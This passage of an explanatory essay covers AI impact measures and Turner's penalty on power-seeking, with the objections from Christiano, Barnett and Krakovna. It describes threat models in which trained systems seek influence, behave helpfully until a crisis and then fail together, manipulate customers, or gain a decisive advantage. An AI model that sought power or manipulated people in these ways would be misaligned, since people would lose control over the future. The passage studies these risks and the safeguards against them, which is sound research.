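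He set out the idea at length in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is best at goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone, and worse at goals such as helping that person work out what is true. As AI systems take over more decisions, society therefore moves towards whatever is easy to measure. Police forces reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures and creating a false sense of security. Companies raise profits, eventually by manipulating their customers. People may really get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind the rest. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

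Capping each AI system's impact does little to limit the combined impact of many systems. Suppose 10,000 systems each reduce people's remaining control over the future by 0.01%, and each has a cap of 0.1%. Every system stays well below its cap, but together they leave people with about 37% of the control they had.

Measuring impact against a baseline in which the system does nothing makes the problem worse. If one company's sales system stopped manipulating customers, a rival's system might win them over by the same means. The outcome would then be almost as bad as if the first system had acted, so the first system's measured impact is close to zero. Every system in the market could pass this test at the same time while manipulating customers.

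Turner answered that limits would at least slow the process down. Each agent could change the world only a little, and none could surprise people with a sudden gain in ability. With a good measure, he thought, the combined impact of many agents would also stay within the sum of their budgets, so people could plan the total. In the example, keeping the overall loss below 10% would require capping each system at about 0.001%, a tenth of the loss each one now causes. But someone would have to set that cap for every developer, which brings back the problem of competition.

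The objection affects how much a safeguard against sudden catastrophe is worth, but the safeguard can be worth having even if it leaves another danger in place. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, with 8 percentage points from drift and 2 from sudden takeovers by single agents. A limit that halves the risk of takeover lowers the total only to 9%. If 8 points came from takeovers and 2 from drift, the same limit would lower the total to 6%.

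Christiano also considered a sudden catastrophe. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, he describes how training can produce systems that seek influence and score well because doing so helps them gain it. They behave helpfully until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. A penalty on gaining power is meant to discourage this kind of influence-seeking. However, it would have to restrain systems whose real goals training had failed to control, and the final collapse would come from many of them failing together. Christiano also wrote that if AI improves fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar story in which one system quickly gains a decisive advantage. The case for limiting individual agents is therefore stronger if one expects faster progress.

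Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating structural risks separately and concentrating on misuse and misalignment. It recommends two lines of defence against misalignment: training methods that make the model itself aligned, and measures such as monitoring and access control that can reduce harm even if the model is misaligned. An impact limit applied outside training would belong to the second line. Structural risks, such as Christiano's drift, would need other remedies.

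### Four uses for an impact measure

These objections don't apply equally to everything people might do with an impact measure. The researcher Matthew Barnett distinguished four uses.

The first is as a *regularizer*, which in machine learning is a term that discourages extreme conclusions from limited data. Barnett imagined an AI that is still learning what people want. It starts with laundry and dishes, and as it gathers evidence the penalty fades, until the AI is confident enough to run a company. This version gives up much of the independence that Turner wanted. If the AI becomes confident in the wrong values, the penalty fades just when people need it.

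Developers could also use an impact measure as a safety protocol during training and testing, when a system may be misaligned and its capabilities are still unknown. They would not have to keep the penalty in the finished product. Barnett was considering systems that develop their own goals in training, and he found it hard to picture exactly how developers would attach a penalty to those goals.

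As an *influence limiter*, the measure would stay in place permanently, in an AI that only answers questions or carries out one bounded task. That task might give people more time to solve the harder parts of alignment. This use is the closest to Turner's safeguard. Barnett was less optimistic about using it to gain time because that would need a great deal of coordination. He expected a low-impact general AI to lose out to more specialized systems that had no impact penalty.

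The last use is what AI safety researchers call *deconfusion*, or making a subject easier to think about clearly. Precise definitions of impact and power could help people reason about AI even if no system is ever given an impact penalty.

| Use | Is the agent too limited to be useful? | Does competition weaken the limit? | Does drift get past it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularizer | Only at first | Yes, by rewarding developers who relax it early | Yes |
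| Safety protocol | Hardly matters in a test | Somewhat, since careful testing takes time | Yes, after release |
| Influence limiter | Yes, for tasks with large effects | Yes | Yes, unless someone limits the total |
| Aid to clear thinking | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### Turner's own judgment

Turner largely accepted the objections. At the end of *Reframing Impact*, in 2020, he wrote that he was "not that excited about actually using impact measures to restrain advanced AI systems". He cited competition, the danger from the first developer to drop the limit, and Christiano's drift. This is compatible with his rough 60% estimate for the conjecture and the penalty on power, because that estimate concerned whether the idea would prevent catastrophe, not whether developers would adopt it. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.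 He was more hopeful than Dai about systems less capable than people, giving a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects across an extremely wide range of real tasks.

Of his four uses, Barnett was excited by deconfusion. He compared it to the history of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now reason about correctly. In arguments about whether AI would seek power, people had pointed out that chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet, or that intelligent animals gather resources. With a definition of power, they could ask which reward functions make it optimal to seek power, and how closely those resemble the ones designers write. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* also valued AUP mainly as deconfusion.

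He later became more critical of the method. When he finished his doctorate in 2022, he called AUP "pointless" for aligning AI with general, human-level abilities, and said he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clarifying concepts, and had also moved on to other work. But she defended the work on power-seeking. She had often used the paper on optimal policies to explain the danger of power-seeking to machine learning researchers at DeepMind, and she thought it might help people design systems without incentives to seek power.

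Turner has since come to doubt even this benefit. In October 2024, he wrote that he was proud of the mathematics but sometimes imagined retracting that paper so that it would stop misleading people into treating optimal policies as a guide to what training produces.

In the same reflections he wrote that AI had developed in a friendlier direction than he had expected, because language models learn ordinary human concepts. A robot built on one would be very unlikely to conclude that its owner wanted a clean floor even if the vases got broken. It would be more likely to break them because it failed to predict the effects of its movements. He still thought AUP might one day help train agents to check with their users before drastic actions, though he added that simply asking them to check might be enough. The tests on office tasks suggest that asking agents to check helps but is not enough.

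*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, shows that researchers still consider the penalty worth developing for language-model agents. It presents the penalty as one form of oversight by weaker systems, to use alongside others, which is a more modest role than the one Turner described in 2019.
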